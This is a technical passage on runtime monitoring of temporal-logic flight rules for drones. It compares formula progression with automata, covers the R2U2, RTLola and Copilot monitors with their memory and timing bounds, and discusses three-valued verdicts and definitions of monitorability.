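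For a drone, such a delay could matter when two rules conflict. Suppose one rule requires the drone to reach 600 ft within five minutes and another requires it to stay below 500 ft for ten minutes. No flight can satisfy both, but a monitor that treats "at least 600" and "below 500" as unrelated propositions would follow the takeoff trace for five minutes before reporting a violation.

To give every verdict as early as possible, the simplifier must turn every formula that no future can violate into "true" and every formula that no future can satisfy into "false". Amjad and colleagues describe a way to do this by translating the formula and its negation into automata and checking whether each accepts any trace. They call this method simple but slow. The designer therefore has to choose between fast simplification, which may deliver some verdicts late, and complete simplification, which may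 take too long. Fast simplification doesn't produce wrong verdicts as long as each replacement preserves the formula's meaning.

### Time units and sampling rates

So far we have assumed that one state arrives per time unit. A real system might have deadlines in milliseconds but sample its sensors every 100 ms. If the time unit had to equal the sampling interval, engineers would need to rewrite every formula whenever they changed the sampling rate. If the monitor instead progressed each formula one millisecond at a time, it would do a hundred steps per reading.

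Doherty and colleagues avoid both by taking the largest step that is safe for a given formula. If samples arrive every m milliseconds and the lower limits of all the formula's timed operators are multiples of m′, the monitor moves forward by the greatest common divisor, n = gcd(m, m′) milliseconds, and subtracts n rather than 1 from the limits at each step. With samples every 100 ms, ◇[0,3037] φ has a lower limit of 0, so the step is gcd(100, 0) = 100 ms, or one per sample. The formula ◇[40,3037] φ needs steps of gcd(100, 40) = 20 ms, or five per sample, because a 100 ms step would skip the start of the window at 40 ms. The upper limit of 3,037 ms doesn't restrict the step size in either case, because the monitor only has to detect that the limit has passed.

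The method lets engineers change the sampling rate without editing the formulas, but a lower limit that shares no factor greater than 1 with the sampling interval requires a lot of computation. Changing the 40 to 41 in this example would reduce the step to 1 ms.

### How formulas grow

Progression can also make a formula longer, because the rules for □, ◇ and U keep the original formula and add rewritten copies of its parts. Suppose that the operator repeats the takeoff command at minute 2. After that reading, the monitor has one deadline for each command:

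◇[0,2] p ∧ ◇[0,4] p ∧ R

A drone that reaches 600 ft within two minutes has also done so within four. ◇[0,2] p therefore implies ◇[0,4] p, so the monitor can delete ◇[0,4] p. In general, ◇[0,a] φ ∧ ◇[0,b] φ is equivalent to ◇[0,c] φ, where c is the smaller of a and b. The takeoff formula therefore never contains more than one deadline besides R, however often the operator repeats the command.

Nested operators leave more to keep track of. Doherty and colleagues tested the formula

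□(¬p → ◇[0,1000] □[0,999] p)

If p stands for "speed is within the limit", this requires that after any reading over the limit, a full second within the limit must begin no more than a second later. After one reading over the limit and one within it, the monitor is left with the original formula and the following alternative:

□[0,899] p ∨ ◇[0,800] □[0,999] p

Either the required one-second period has already begun and has 900 ms left, or it must begin within the next 800 ms. If the speed exceeds the limit again, another copy of the requirement is added, which the monitor again removes by subsumption.

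Other formulas offer no such shortcut. According to Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, one progression step takes time proportional to the length of the formula but can double that length. After n states, the formula can therefore have a length of the order of

|φ| · 2ⁿ

where |φ| is its original length. At ten states per second, three seconds would be enough to multiply the length by about a billion. With suitable simplification the growth does stop eventually, because only finitely many different formulas can arise from the original one. But their number can be doubly exponential in |φ|, of the order of 2 to the power 2^|φ|, so this limit is of little practical help. Two research groups cited by Amjad and colleagues found that simplifying at every step kept formulas manageable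 in most practical uses, while Roşu and Havelund warned that some pathological formulas still grow exponentially.

### The timing experiments of 2009

In 2009 Doherty and colleagues measured how much computation progression required on the helicopter's onboard 1.4 GHz computer, with a new state every 100 ms. They used two formulas typical of their application and artificial sequences of true and false values, chosen to minimize or maximize the computation needed to progress each formula.

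| Formula | Time per formula and step | Formulas that fit into 100 ms in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| □◇[0,1000] p (p is never false for more than a second) | about 30 to 47 µs | about 2,500 |
| □(¬p → ◇[0,1000] □[0,999] p) | 32 to 72 µs | over 1,300 |

While p was true, each step left the first formula unchanged and took about 30 microseconds. When p became false, the monitor also had to track a deadline, and the time rose to about 40 microseconds. It peaked at 47 microseconds in the step where p became true again and the formula returned to its original form. Because subsumption leaves only one deadline, the time per step did not depend on the length of the limit, even when it was one hour instead of one second.

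The two capacities in the table are based on different timings. The 2,500 figure uses the average time over the worst sequence. At the peak of 47 microseconds, only about 2,100 formulas would fit, so a monitor with 2,500 would briefly fall behind and then catch up. The 1,300 figure uses the peak of 72 microseconds, so a monitor with that many formulas would keep up at every step. Based on the average time, about 1,500 copies of the nested formula would fit.

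A helicopter needs most of its computing power for other tasks. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, calculated that 5% of the processor was enough for 125 copies of the first formula or 75 of the second. Their emergency-relief missions used a few dozen formulas at most, and usually only a few at a time, so progression was fast enough for these missions even on a computer that is slow by today's standards.

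However, the researchers made up the values of p, a single proposition, so these synthetic tests measured only speed, not how reliably a monitor detects failures on a real aircraft. Doherty and colleagues report that the most complex conditions in their application took a small constant multiple of these times. The measurements also exclude the work of collecting and processing sensor data, which the group considered the likelier bottleneck. Both formulas simplify well, so the results don't show how long it would take to check formulas that don't.

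### Progression compared with automata

The main alternative is to translate the formula into a finite automaton, a fixed set of nodes joined by arrows, before the flight. Each new state moves the monitor along one arrow, and each node has a verdict. Every distinct formula that progression can produce, once fully simplified, corresponds to one node. The takeoff rule with one reading per minute produces seven such formulas: R alone, R with each of the five remaining deadlines from ◇[0,4] p to ◇[0,0] p, and false. With one reading per second, it would produce 302.

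An automaton therefore has to cover every possible trace, while progression produces only the formulas that arise in the actual flight. In the worst case, building the automaton takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but each monitoring step is then a fast lookup.

Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on a laptop with two large sets of formulas, one from a competition for tools that generate systems from specifications and the other from business-process logs. Their progression monitor, ProgMon, also runs one extra check after every state. If the trace so far satisfies the original formula, ProgMon checks whether any future could still violate it, and otherwise whether any future could still satisfy it. That gives it the complete verdicts that simple replacements miss. Each method had 180 seconds to process a whole trace. On the 3,637 pairs of formulas and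 traces from business processes, the results were:

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time for a completed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton (built with the Spot library) | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

When the automaton method failed, it was nearly always while building the automaton, which took more than 90% of the method's total time. The business-process formulas are especially hard to translate into automata because they are conjunctions of many small rules. Over both sets, progression completed 18% more pairs than automata, but where both succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. The parallel version starts monitoring by progression while a separate thread builds the automaton, and switches to the automaton if it is finished in time. This version completed about 30% more pairs than automata alone.

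The progression monitor, ProgMon, spent an average of 62% of its time checking possible futures. Whenever it ran out of time on a pair that the automaton had completed, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this is because proving that no suitable future exists is harder for their software than finding one.

Progression had a larger advantage on formulas that contain arithmetic. One example requires a number x to increase at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If x is 0 and then 3, it can no longer equal 2 without decreasing, and ProgMon detects this at once because it combines the two requirements. The same kind of reasoning would expose the conflict between the 600 ft and 500 ft rules at minute 0. On 36 problems of this type, ProgMon completed 32 and the automaton method 19, and ProgMon was faster on every problem that both completed. No method can succeed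 on all such formulas, since the general problem is undecidable.

These results are only indirect evidence about flight. The operators in the formulas had no time limits. The reported times are also totals for whole traces, whereas a drone that samples every 100 ms needs a limit on the slowest single step. Step times are nearly constant for an automaton that fits in memory, but with progression a single state can trigger a long check.

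Progression is more flexible, however. In the Linköping system, a formula for a single action reaches the monitor only as that action begins. Progression can start on the formula immediately, while an automaton would have to be built beforehand or during the flight. Progression also keeps the parts of a large conjunction separate, so the monitor can report which rule the system violated. Winkler and colleagues describe this as hard to do with a single automaton for all the rules. A long construction time matters much less for a fixed set of rules that a fleet will use for years, because engineers only have to build the automaton once.

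## Monitors with fixed memory and a known delay

A drone has a fixed amount of memory, computing time and electrical power, and its monitor can use only a share of them throughout the flight. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires that engineers be able to calculate the monitor's peak use of all three from the specification alone. They can then check before the flight whether the hardware is sufficient, which rules out failures such as running out of memory or a sudden drop in voltage. Formula progression gives no such guarantee in general, because a formula can grow during the flight and a single state can trigger a long check. The delay before a verdict also needs a bound, because a system that has to respond to a violation must allow for the longest possible delay.

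Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann designed the monitor R2U2 around these limits in 2014. The name stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit", after three demands that Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, derive from the rules of aviation authorities and NASA:

- **Realizable:** engineers can express real requirements in the monitor's language and run it on different platforms and in different stages of a mission.
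- **Responsive:** the monitor reports both satisfaction and violation of a rule within a tight time limit known in advance.
- **Unobtrusive:** the monitor does not change the behaviour or timing of the aircraft, and stays within its limits on size, weight, power and bandwidth.

The last demand varies with the aircraft. NASA's Swift was already certified for flight, so R2U2 could only read from its data bus. On another NASA system, R2U2 could also send messages. R2U2 runs either as software or on an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. On an FPGA, it does not share processor time or memory with the flight software.

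### Two observers for each formula

R2U2's rules are written in MLTL, and the monitor gives a verdict for every time step rather than one for the whole flight. The verdict for a time step may depend on later readings, so R2U2 runs two small monitors, called observers, for each formula.

The synchronous observer uses the current state to output true, false or "maybe" (R2U2's term for "not yet known") at every clock tick. The asynchronous observer outputs a verdict only when it is exact, together with the time step it applies to. The intervals in the formula determine the longest possible wait. For example, the verdict on ◇[0,5] p for minute 0 must be available by minute 5, or earlier if the drone reaches 600 ft earlier.

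An asynchronous observer that is waiting for data looks the same from outside as one that has crashed. The synchronous observer's steady output shows that the monitor is still running and suits onboard systems that expect a value at fixed times. R2U2 can also pass the verdicts to a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that estimates which fault is the most likely cause.

### The algorithm for "always for the next k steps"

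The asynchronous observer for □[0,k] φ needs very little memory. It stores a time stamp m, the start of the current unbroken run of steps at which φ has been true, and whether φ was true at the previous step. When the value of φ at step t arrives, the observer does the following:

1. If φ is true but was not true at the previous step, it sets m to t.
2. If φ is false, it outputs (false, t).
3. If φ is true and m ≤ t − k, it outputs (true, t − k).
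4. Otherwise it outputs nothing.

An output pair covers its own time step and all earlier steps still waiting for a verdict. The pair (false, t) can cover them all because φ failed at step t, which is in each of their windows. In the third rule, φ has been true at every step from t − k to t, which is the window that begins at t − k.

The table shows the algorithm applied to □[0,2] (speed < 50), which requires the speed to be below 50 now and for the next two seconds. It uses the speeds from the speed rule, plus two more.

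| Second | Speed | speed < 50 | m | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | true | 0 | none | |
| 1 | 47 | true | 0 | none | |
| 2 | 51 | false | 0 | (false, 2) | false for seconds 0, 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 48 | true | 3 | none | |
| 4 | 46 | true | 3 | none | |
| 5 | 44 | true | 3 | (true, 3) | true for second 3 |

The observer reports a violation immediately but needs k steps to report "true". A window of an hour would require the same memory, apart from a few extra bits for larger time stamps. For an interval that starts later, as in □[a,b] φ, the observer can run the same algorithm with k = b − a and subtract a from the time stamps in its output.

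### The takeoff rule with both observers

The same algorithm can check the takeoff deadline, since ◇[0,5] p means the same as ¬□[0,5] ¬p. The observer detects six consecutive readings below 600 ft. On the takeoff trace, ¬p is true from minute 0, so m is 0. The condition m ≤ 5 − 5 first holds at minute 5, so □[0,5] ¬p is true for minute 0 and the deadline formula ◇[0,5] p is false. Because minute 0 also had a takeoff command, the takeoff rule is false for that minute too.

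| Minute | Altitude (ft) | Synchronous observer | Asynchronous observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | maybe | none |
| 1 | 60 | true | none |
| 2 | 150 | true | none |
| 3 | 260 | true | none |
| 4 | 380 | true | none |
| 5 | 490 | true | (false, 0), then (true, 5) |

From minute 1 on there is no new command, so the synchronous observer returns true regardless of altitude. It never goes back to replace the "maybe" for minute 0, so an operator who watched only this observer would never learn of the missed deadline. The asynchronous observer works through the time steps in order and holds back its verdicts for minutes 1 to 4 until it has decided minute 0. The pair (true, 5) then covers minutes 1 to 5.

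A synchronous observer can also have memory. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) describes three-valued observers written in Lustre, a language for control software, that store partial results until they can give a definite verdict on the whole trace. One checks □[2,4] ◇[3,5] reach, which requires "reach" to be true at some point in the window three to five ticks after each of ticks 2, 3 and 4. The last relevant tick is 9, but the observer returned true at tick 7, which lies in all three windows. It needs about ten one-bit registers and, once compiled to C, takes 8.2 nanoseconds per tick, compared with 95.5 for a rule with longer intervals.

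### How delays determine memory

The "always" algorithm has only one input. An operator such as "or" has two, and they may arrive at different times even though the operator has to combine values for the same time step. R2U2 therefore gives each part of a formula a queue for its verdicts. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, calculate the number of entries in the queue of a part φ as

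max(longest delay of φ's siblings − shortest delay of φ, 0) + 1

The siblings of φ are the other inputs of the same operator. An atomic proposition has a delay of 0. "Not", "and" and "or" add no delay, so their shortest and longest delays are the shortest and longest among their inputs. A temporal operator with the interval [a,b] adds a to the shortest delay and b to the longest.

R2U2 treats the takeoff rule as ¬(cmd = takeoff) ∨ ◇[0,5] p. The two inputs of the "or" need these queues:

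| Input | Shortest delay | Longest delay | Sibling's longest delay | Queue entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(cmd = takeoff) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ◇[0,5] p | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The value of the command is available immediately, but at minute 5 the "or" may still need its value from minute 0, so the queue may have to hold six values, for minutes 0 to 5. On the takeoff trace, the queue contains only two entries, (false, 0) and (true, 5), because R2U2 merges consecutive equal verdicts and keeps the latest time stamp. If the command changed every minute, R2U2 could not merge any of them, so the designer has to reserve space for all six.

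With one reading per second instead of one per minute, the queue would need 301 entries. The memory for a deadline therefore depends on the number of time steps it spans, and a slower sampling rate saves memory but makes the check coarser. The formula is also reliable only if the program uses the queues correctly. While constructing their correctness proofs, Aurandt and her co-authors found that version 3.0 sometimes read and wrote queues incorrectly, and that two extra entries in each queue had hidden these errors.

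### The bounds of 2014

Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann proved general limits for both kinds of observer:

- **Memory of an asynchronous observer:** at most (2 + ⌈log₂ n⌉) · 2 · b · w bits.
- **Time per step of an asynchronous observer:** O(d · log₂ log₂ max(w, n)), meaning that it grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor.
- **Circuit size of a synchronous observer:** at most 11 · q two-input gates, the elementary circuits that compute, for example, the "and" of two bits.

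Here n is the current time step, b is the number of operators with two inputs ("and" or "until"), and w is the longest delay along any chain of operators in the formula. The depth d is the number of operators nested inside one another, and q is the total number of operators.

The memory bound follows from the size of the queues. Each of the b operators has two queues of up to w entries, and each entry has a time stamp of ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits plus two more bits. For the takeoff rule, with one reading per second on a two-hour mission, n reaches 7,200, which takes 13 bits. With b = 1 and w = 300, the queues hold at most 600 entries of 15 bits each, which is 9,000 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the mission adds one bit to each entry.

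The double logarithm in the time bound comes from arithmetic on time stamps. A time stamp has about log₂ n bits, and a circuit can add or compare two such numbers in about log₂ log₂ n layers of gates. This number is small for any realistic mission, so in practice the depth of the formula determines the time.

The takeoff rule is ¬((cmd = takeoff) ∧ □[0,5] ¬p) in R2U2's original operators. It has four operators, so its synchronous observer needs at most 44 gates. This limit would be the same for a five-hour deadline, because the observer does not store earlier readings.

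### Changing rules without rebuilding the circuit

If engineers build a circuit for one formula, they have to redesign it and fit it onto the chip again whenever the formula changes. R2U2 instead has general circuits for the operators, and a compiler translates each formula into a list of instructions that determine which results go to which operator. Rozier and Schumann describe changing the rules of the FPGA version by sending it a new binary file. An aircraft can then use different rules for takeoff, for its main task and for landing. The project's current documentation, R2U2's *Overview*, expands the second R as "Reconfigurable" instead of "Responsive".

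Version 3 of the software, released in 2023, can also load a new configuration during a mission, which is useful where any change to the program's code would require a new certification. The compiler estimates time and memory use before the flight and stores a subformula shared by several rules only once. The C version reserves all its memory in advance, so a set of rules that doesn't fit will fail to load.

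Aurandt and her co-authors translated this version into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and added more built-in operators. The old version had no instruction for "or" and expressed φ ∨ ψ as ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), which took four instructions instead of one. It also waited for both inputs of an "until" even when one was enough for a verdict, a delay that the new version avoids. The researchers compared the two versions on four sets of formulas, two from real spacecraft and rockets and two random:

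| Measure | Improvement over version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Time within which 95% of steps finished | 1.5 to 10.5 times shorter |
| Memory for queues | 1.5 to 3 times smaller |
| Memory for instructions | 2 to 2.7 times smaller |

The Rust version also ran on a microcontroller with a 48 MHz clock and 48 kilobytes of working memory. A step took 2.5 milliseconds on average for 16 rules from a sounding rocket and 5.4 milliseconds for 22 rules from the small satellite CySat-I. At ten readings per second, both sets of rules would leave most of the processor's time free, though steps could take longer than these averages in the worst case.

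### A reprogrammable monitor beside the processor

FPGAs run at lower clock rates than modern processors and have limited bandwidth for exchanging data with them, so an FPGA monitor may be too slow to check software instruction by instruction. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a monitor that manufacturers could put on the same chip as the processor. Engineers can load new formulas into it without changing its circuit.

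The design consists of identical processing elements that can each compute "not", "and", "or" or "implies" or pass a value on unchanged. The elements write their results into queues whose cells contain "true", "false" or "maybe". For ◇[0,5] p, a new "maybe" enters the queue at position 0 at every step, and the older cells move up by one. If p is true, every "maybe" in positions 0 to 5 becomes "true". If p is false, only a "maybe" at position 5 becomes "false", because that cell's interval ends at this step. On the takeoff trace, the cell for minute 0 reaches position 5 at minute 5 and becomes "false".

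The verdict leaves the queue only when its cell reaches the exit, so the delay is always the same. If the drone reached 600 ft at minute 2, R2U2's asynchronous observer could immediately return true for minute 0, whereas this design would keep that verdict in the queue until minute 6. In exchange, the circuit accepts one set of readings and produces one verdict every clock cycle. Any element can also serve any operator. In FPGA designs with a fixed number of circuits for each operator, a formula with too many "untils" might not fit even if circuits for other operators were idle.

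Hebballi and her colleagues calculated the design's size and speed using a standard library of 32-nanometre components. The largest version, which handles 16 atomic propositions and 16 operators, would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.13% of a typical processor chip, and run at 1.25 GHz. In a simulation of a smaller version, loading a new formula took 41 clock cycles. Verdicts came 8 cycles late for "if a, then b in the next cycle" and 11 cycles late for a ∨ ◇[1,3] b. The formulas themselves require waits of only one and three cycles, and the stages of the circuit add the rest.

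The researchers have not reported a manufactured chip, and they designed the monitor for fast software rather than slow flight manoeuvres. An interval can span at most 256 time steps, so at one reading per second the 300-second takeoff deadline would not fit into one operator. Engineers could write it as ◇[0,150] ◇[0,150] p, which means the same as ◇[0,300] p.

### Averages and counts in RTLola

The temporal logic in all these designs cannot compute averages or counts. In RTLola, the stream language introduced earlier, such calculations are part of the rule itself. The following example adapts a rule about average altitude from Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, which describes monitors for the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter:

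```
input speed: Float
output mean_speed @1Hz := speed.aggregate(over: 10s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
trigger mean_speed >= 50.0
```

The first line declares a stream of speed readings. The second computes their average over the last ten seconds, once per second (@1Hz), and supplies 0.0 if there is no average yet. The third raises an alarm when the average reaches 50. Speeds of 42, 47, 51 and 48 violate the original speed rule, but their average is 47, so the brief excess would not trigger this alarm.

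RTLola can also compute sums, counts, minima and maxima over a window. Because it evaluates the window at fixed times, it can detect that data has stopped arriving. One rule for a German Aerospace Center research helicopter raises an alarm if the satellite navigation receiver has sent fewer than ten updates in three seconds. In that system, the monitor can send an alarm from a rule with fixed evaluation times only when the next data arrives, which adds a short delay.

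RTLola's software calculates how much memory the monitor needs before the flight by building a graph with a node for each stream and an arrow for each use of one stream by another. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the arrow reaching furthest into the past determines how many values of a stream the monitor must keep. For example, calculating a slope from the current altitude and the one three readings earlier requires keeping four values.

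Windows need a different method, because a ten-second window could contain ten readings or ten thousand. RTLola divides the window into panes and stores a summary of each. In the speed example, it stores the sum and count of the readings in each of ten one-second panes. Every second, the monitor drops the oldest pane, starts a new one, and divides the total of the sums by the total of the counts. If each number takes four bytes, the window takes 80 bytes, however many readings the sensor sends.

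The method works only for functions that can be computed from such summaries. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (2017) gives these limits for a window of r seconds with panes of z seconds:

| Function | Readings at a fixed rate of y per second | Readings at a variable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, count or average | the smaller of r/z and r · y values | r/z values, but at least one |
| Median | r · y values | no limit |

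A median over ten seconds at 100 readings per second would therefore need room for 1,000 readings. If the rate varied, no amount of memory would be certain to be enough. *Two Ways to See the Future* (2026), which extends RTLola with references to future values, gives a rule whose memory use nobody can bound in advance because it depends on the time between two takeoffs. In either case, the analysis reveals the problem before the flight, so the engineer can change the rule.

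For the research helicopter, Baumeister and colleagues translated three sets of rules into FPGA circuits. The rules covered the permitted flight area, the plausibility of sensor readings and the agreement between sensors. According to the design software, each set needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts at peak load.

### Copilot and the cost of changing a rule

Copilot, the language behind the NASA drone monitors mentioned earlier, also works with streams of values. An engineer can define a counter as its own previous value plus one, or define an average over a fixed number of past readings. The compiler translates these definitions into a C program that uses constant memory and constant time per step. Unlike RTLola, Copilot has no built-in windows measured in seconds, so an average over the last 100 readings covers a different length of time if the sampling rate changes.

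Copilot produces a new program for each set of rules, and RTLola's FPGA compiler produces a new circuit. Engineers have to check and install each new version. R2U2 keeps the same program and loads only new instructions, which makes changing a rule during a mission much easier. But that program has to work correctly for every formula anyone might load, and Aurandt et al. acknowledge that this makes it harder to verify than a monitor compiled for one specification.

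## What a verdict proves and how the monitor is proved correct

LTL defines what it means for an infinite trace to satisfy a formula, but a monitor only ever has the finite part recorded so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, close this gap with three truth values. Let u be the trace so far, and let uσ be the same trace followed by an infinite continuation σ. The verdict on a formula φ is:

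- **true**, if uσ ⊨ φ for every σ;
- **false**, if uσ ⊨ φ for no σ;
- **not yet known** in all other cases.

They argue that having only two verdicts would be misleading. For example, the formula ¬atB U atA is the part of the waypoint rule that keeps an aircraft away from B until it has reached A. While the aircraft is still on its way, "false" would be a false alarm, and "true" would hide the possibility that it goes to B first. With three values, the verdict is "not yet known" until the aircraft reaches one of the two waypoints.

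The continuations include some that no real drone could fly. At minute 4 of the takeoff trace, the altitude is 380 ft, and the drone has never gained more than 120 ft in a minute. A continuation in which it gains 220 ft in the last minute still counts, so the verdict remains "not yet known". A verdict of "false" is therefore certain whatever the drone can do, but an engineer who knows the drone may reach the same conclusion earlier.

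The verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first state arrives, ◇a, ◇¬a and ◇b are all "not yet known". Yet ◇a ∨ ◇¬a is already true, because a must be either true or false in the first state, while ◇a ∨ ◇b is still open. Bauer and his co-authors concluded that nobody could define the three-valued logic operator by operator. Amjad and colleagues have since done so by replacing each formula's single truth value with two sets of traces, those that establish the formula and those that refute it. For an "or", the first set includes every finite trace whose continuations each satisfy at least one side, even if neither side is settled yet.

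### Building the automaton

Bauer and colleagues turn this definition into a monitor in six steps:

1. Write down the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a set of nodes with arrows between them that accepts an infinite trace if the trace can pass through certain marked nodes infinitely often.
3. For each node, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite trace starting from there. This is the emptiness check.
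4. Treat the nodes that pass as the accepting nodes of an automaton for finite traces. The automaton for φ now accepts u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts u exactly when some continuation violates φ.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each new state of the system leads to exactly one node.
6. Combine the two into one automaton whose nodes are pairs (the product), give each pair a verdict, and merge nodes that always lead to the same verdicts.

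The verdict for a pair depends on which of the two automata accept the trace so far:

| Some continuation satisfies φ | Some continuation violates φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not yet known |
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |

For ¬atB U atA, each automaton has two nodes, so the product has four, and merging leaves three. The monitor starts at the node for "not yet known" and stays there while the aircraft is at neither waypoint. It moves to "true" if the aircraft reaches A, and to "false" if the aircraft reaches B before A. The monitor never leaves either node, so monitoring can stop there.

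The emptiness check makes the verdicts as early as possible. Simple progression cannot settle (○a) ∨ (○¬a) in advance, but the automaton for its negation accepts no trace. The automaton's starting node therefore fails the check, and the monitor returns "true" before the first state arrives.

Some other methods report a violation only once the trace contains a complete explanation of it, called an informative prefix. Their verdicts depend on how the formula is written. The formulas □(speed < 50), □(speed < 50 ∨ ○false) and □(speed < 50 ∨ ◇false) have the same meaning, because "false" holds in no state. After a reading of 51, such a method reports a violation of the first formula immediately and of the second formula after one more state, but it never reports a violation of the third. The automaton built by the six steps reports all three violations at that reading.

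The drawback is that the automaton can be very large. For a formula of length n, the translation in step 2 can produce a number of nodes exponential in n, and step 5 can add a second exponential. The worst case is the same as for progression, of the order of 2^(2ⁿ) nodes, which is about four billion for n = 5. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a doubly exponential number of nodes, so no construction can avoid this in general. Practical formulas need far fewer nodes. Bauer and colleagues tested their method on LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications, and the monitors that could reach a verdict had about as many nodes as the formulas had symbols. Their software can also skip step 5 and keep track of all the nodes that the trace could have reached, which avoids the second exponential but requires more work per state.

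### Properties that a finite trace can settle

A finite trace is a bad prefix of a property if no continuation satisfies the property, and a good prefix if every continuation does. In these terms, every infinite trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix. A property is a co-safety property if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. With p again standing for "altitude is at least 600 ft", the running examples compare as follows:

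| Formula | Safety | Co-safety |
|---|---|---|
| □(speed < 50) | yes | no |
| ◇p | no | yes |
| ◇[0,5] p | yes | yes |
| ¬atB U atA | no | yes |
| □(cmd = takeoff → ◇[0,5] p) | yes | no |
| □(cmd = takeoff → ◇p) | no | no |

The last formula requires every takeoff command to be followed eventually by an altitude of 600 ft. After any finite trace u, the formula can still turn out to be true or false. It is true if the drone stays at 600 ft forever after u, because every command is then followed by 600 ft. It is false if the operator gives another takeoff command after u and the drone then stays on the ground forever. The verdict is therefore always "not yet known".

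With the five-minute deadline, the first argument no longer works, because the takeoff trace misses the deadline at minute 5 and no continuation can change that. The second argument still works.

Formulas that no finite trace can settle are common. Bauer and colleagues found that 43 of the 97 usable formulas in their collection produced a monitor with a single node, "not yet known". An engineer who builds the automaton can see before the flight that the monitor will never reach a verdict. An engineer who uses progression gets no such warning. On the rule without a deadline, progression would keep rewriting the formula for the whole flight and look like any other monitor that hasn't yet found a violation.

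### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Researchers disagree about how much a monitor must be able to settle before a property counts as monitorable. Amjad and colleagues compare the main definitions, which include these three, from the most to the least permissive:

| Definition | Requirement | Example that fails the next definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly monitorable | At least one finite trace settles the property | ○ok ∨ □◇contact |
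| Monitorable (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) | Every finite trace has a continuation that settles it | □(speed < 50) |
| Strongly monitorable | Every infinite trace settles it after finitely many states | none |

In the first example, ok means that a self-test has passed, and □◇contact means that radio contact recurs forever. If the self-test passes in the second state, the formula is true. If it doesn't, the formula depends only on □◇contact, which no finite trace can settle, so the monitor is useless from then on. Bauer and colleagues call a trace after which no verdict is possible an ugly prefix, and their definition rules out properties that have one.

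The speed rule has no ugly prefix, because a reading of 50 or more could violate it at any time. But if the drone always stays below 50, no finite trace can prove that it always will. Strong monitorability also excludes properties with this problem. Amjad and colleagues proved that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety properties, such as ◇[0,5] p.

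The choice of definition affects how engineers can combine rules. Combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives a monitorable property, so if each rule in a set is monitorable, the whole set is too. Weak monitorability can be lost when rules are combined. For example, ○ok ∨ □◇contact and ○¬ok ∨ □◇contact are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to □◇contact, which is not.

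Bauer and colleagues also corrected a popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. Their counterexample, with propositions that fit a delivery drone, is:

((waiting ∨ flying) U delivered) ∨ □waiting

Under this formula, the drone must wait or fly until it has delivered its parcel, or else wait forever. The formula is monitorable because a delivery settles it as true, and a state in which the drone is neither waiting, flying nor delivering settles it as false. But it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. A drone that waits forever satisfies it and a drone that flies forever violates it, yet the verdict stays "not yet known" in both cases. If a monitor for a safety property never reports a violation, the property holds, but for this formula the absence of a reported violation doesn't show whether it holds.

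All these definitions assume that another state will always arrive. If the drone's radio fails at minute 3, the monitor never receives the reading for minute 5 and so can never determine whether the deadline was met. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Aceto and others showing that, if traces may end, the only strongly monitorable properties are those that hold for all traces or for none.

Unmonitorable properties can also be given provisional verdicts. A four-valued logic called RV-LTL replaces "not yet known" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the trace ended now. For the takeoff rule without a deadline, the verdict would be "presumably false" from the command until the drone reached 600 ft, and "presumably true" afterwards. This is useful to an operator, but the verdict can change at any time and may depend on chance. Amjad and colleagues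 give the example of a light that alternates between on and off and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but the provisional verdict is "presumably false" whenever the observation ends while the light is off.

### The scope of a verdict

A verdict of "false" proves that the recorded trace violates the formula, and "true" proves that it satisfies the formula, whatever happens later. For the takeoff rule, the monitor can never return "true", because a later takeoff command could still go unfulfilled. After a faultless two-hour flight, the verdict is still "not yet known", which for a safety property means "no violation so far". If the outer □ has a time limit, as in MLTL, the verdict becomes "true" once the last deadline has passed without a violation.

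The proof covers only this one trace, and Bauer and colleagues point out that a monitor can't extend it using one of the main techniques of verification. In a model with finitely many states, a run that returns to an earlier state could repeat the same loop for ever, so a verification program can be used to draw conclusions about infinite runs from a finite one. But a monitor records only a few variables. A drone that is back at 380 ft and the same speed may have less charge in its battery, so the repetition proves nothing about what comes next.

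Detecting a violation doesn't prevent it either. In an earlier version of their paper, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) limit runtime verification to detection and leave any reaction to other parts of the system. The trace is also only a sample of the flight. The drone might briefly have exceeded 50 between readings of 42 and 47, and a monitor that checks the readings correctly would not detect it.

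### Proofs about the algorithms

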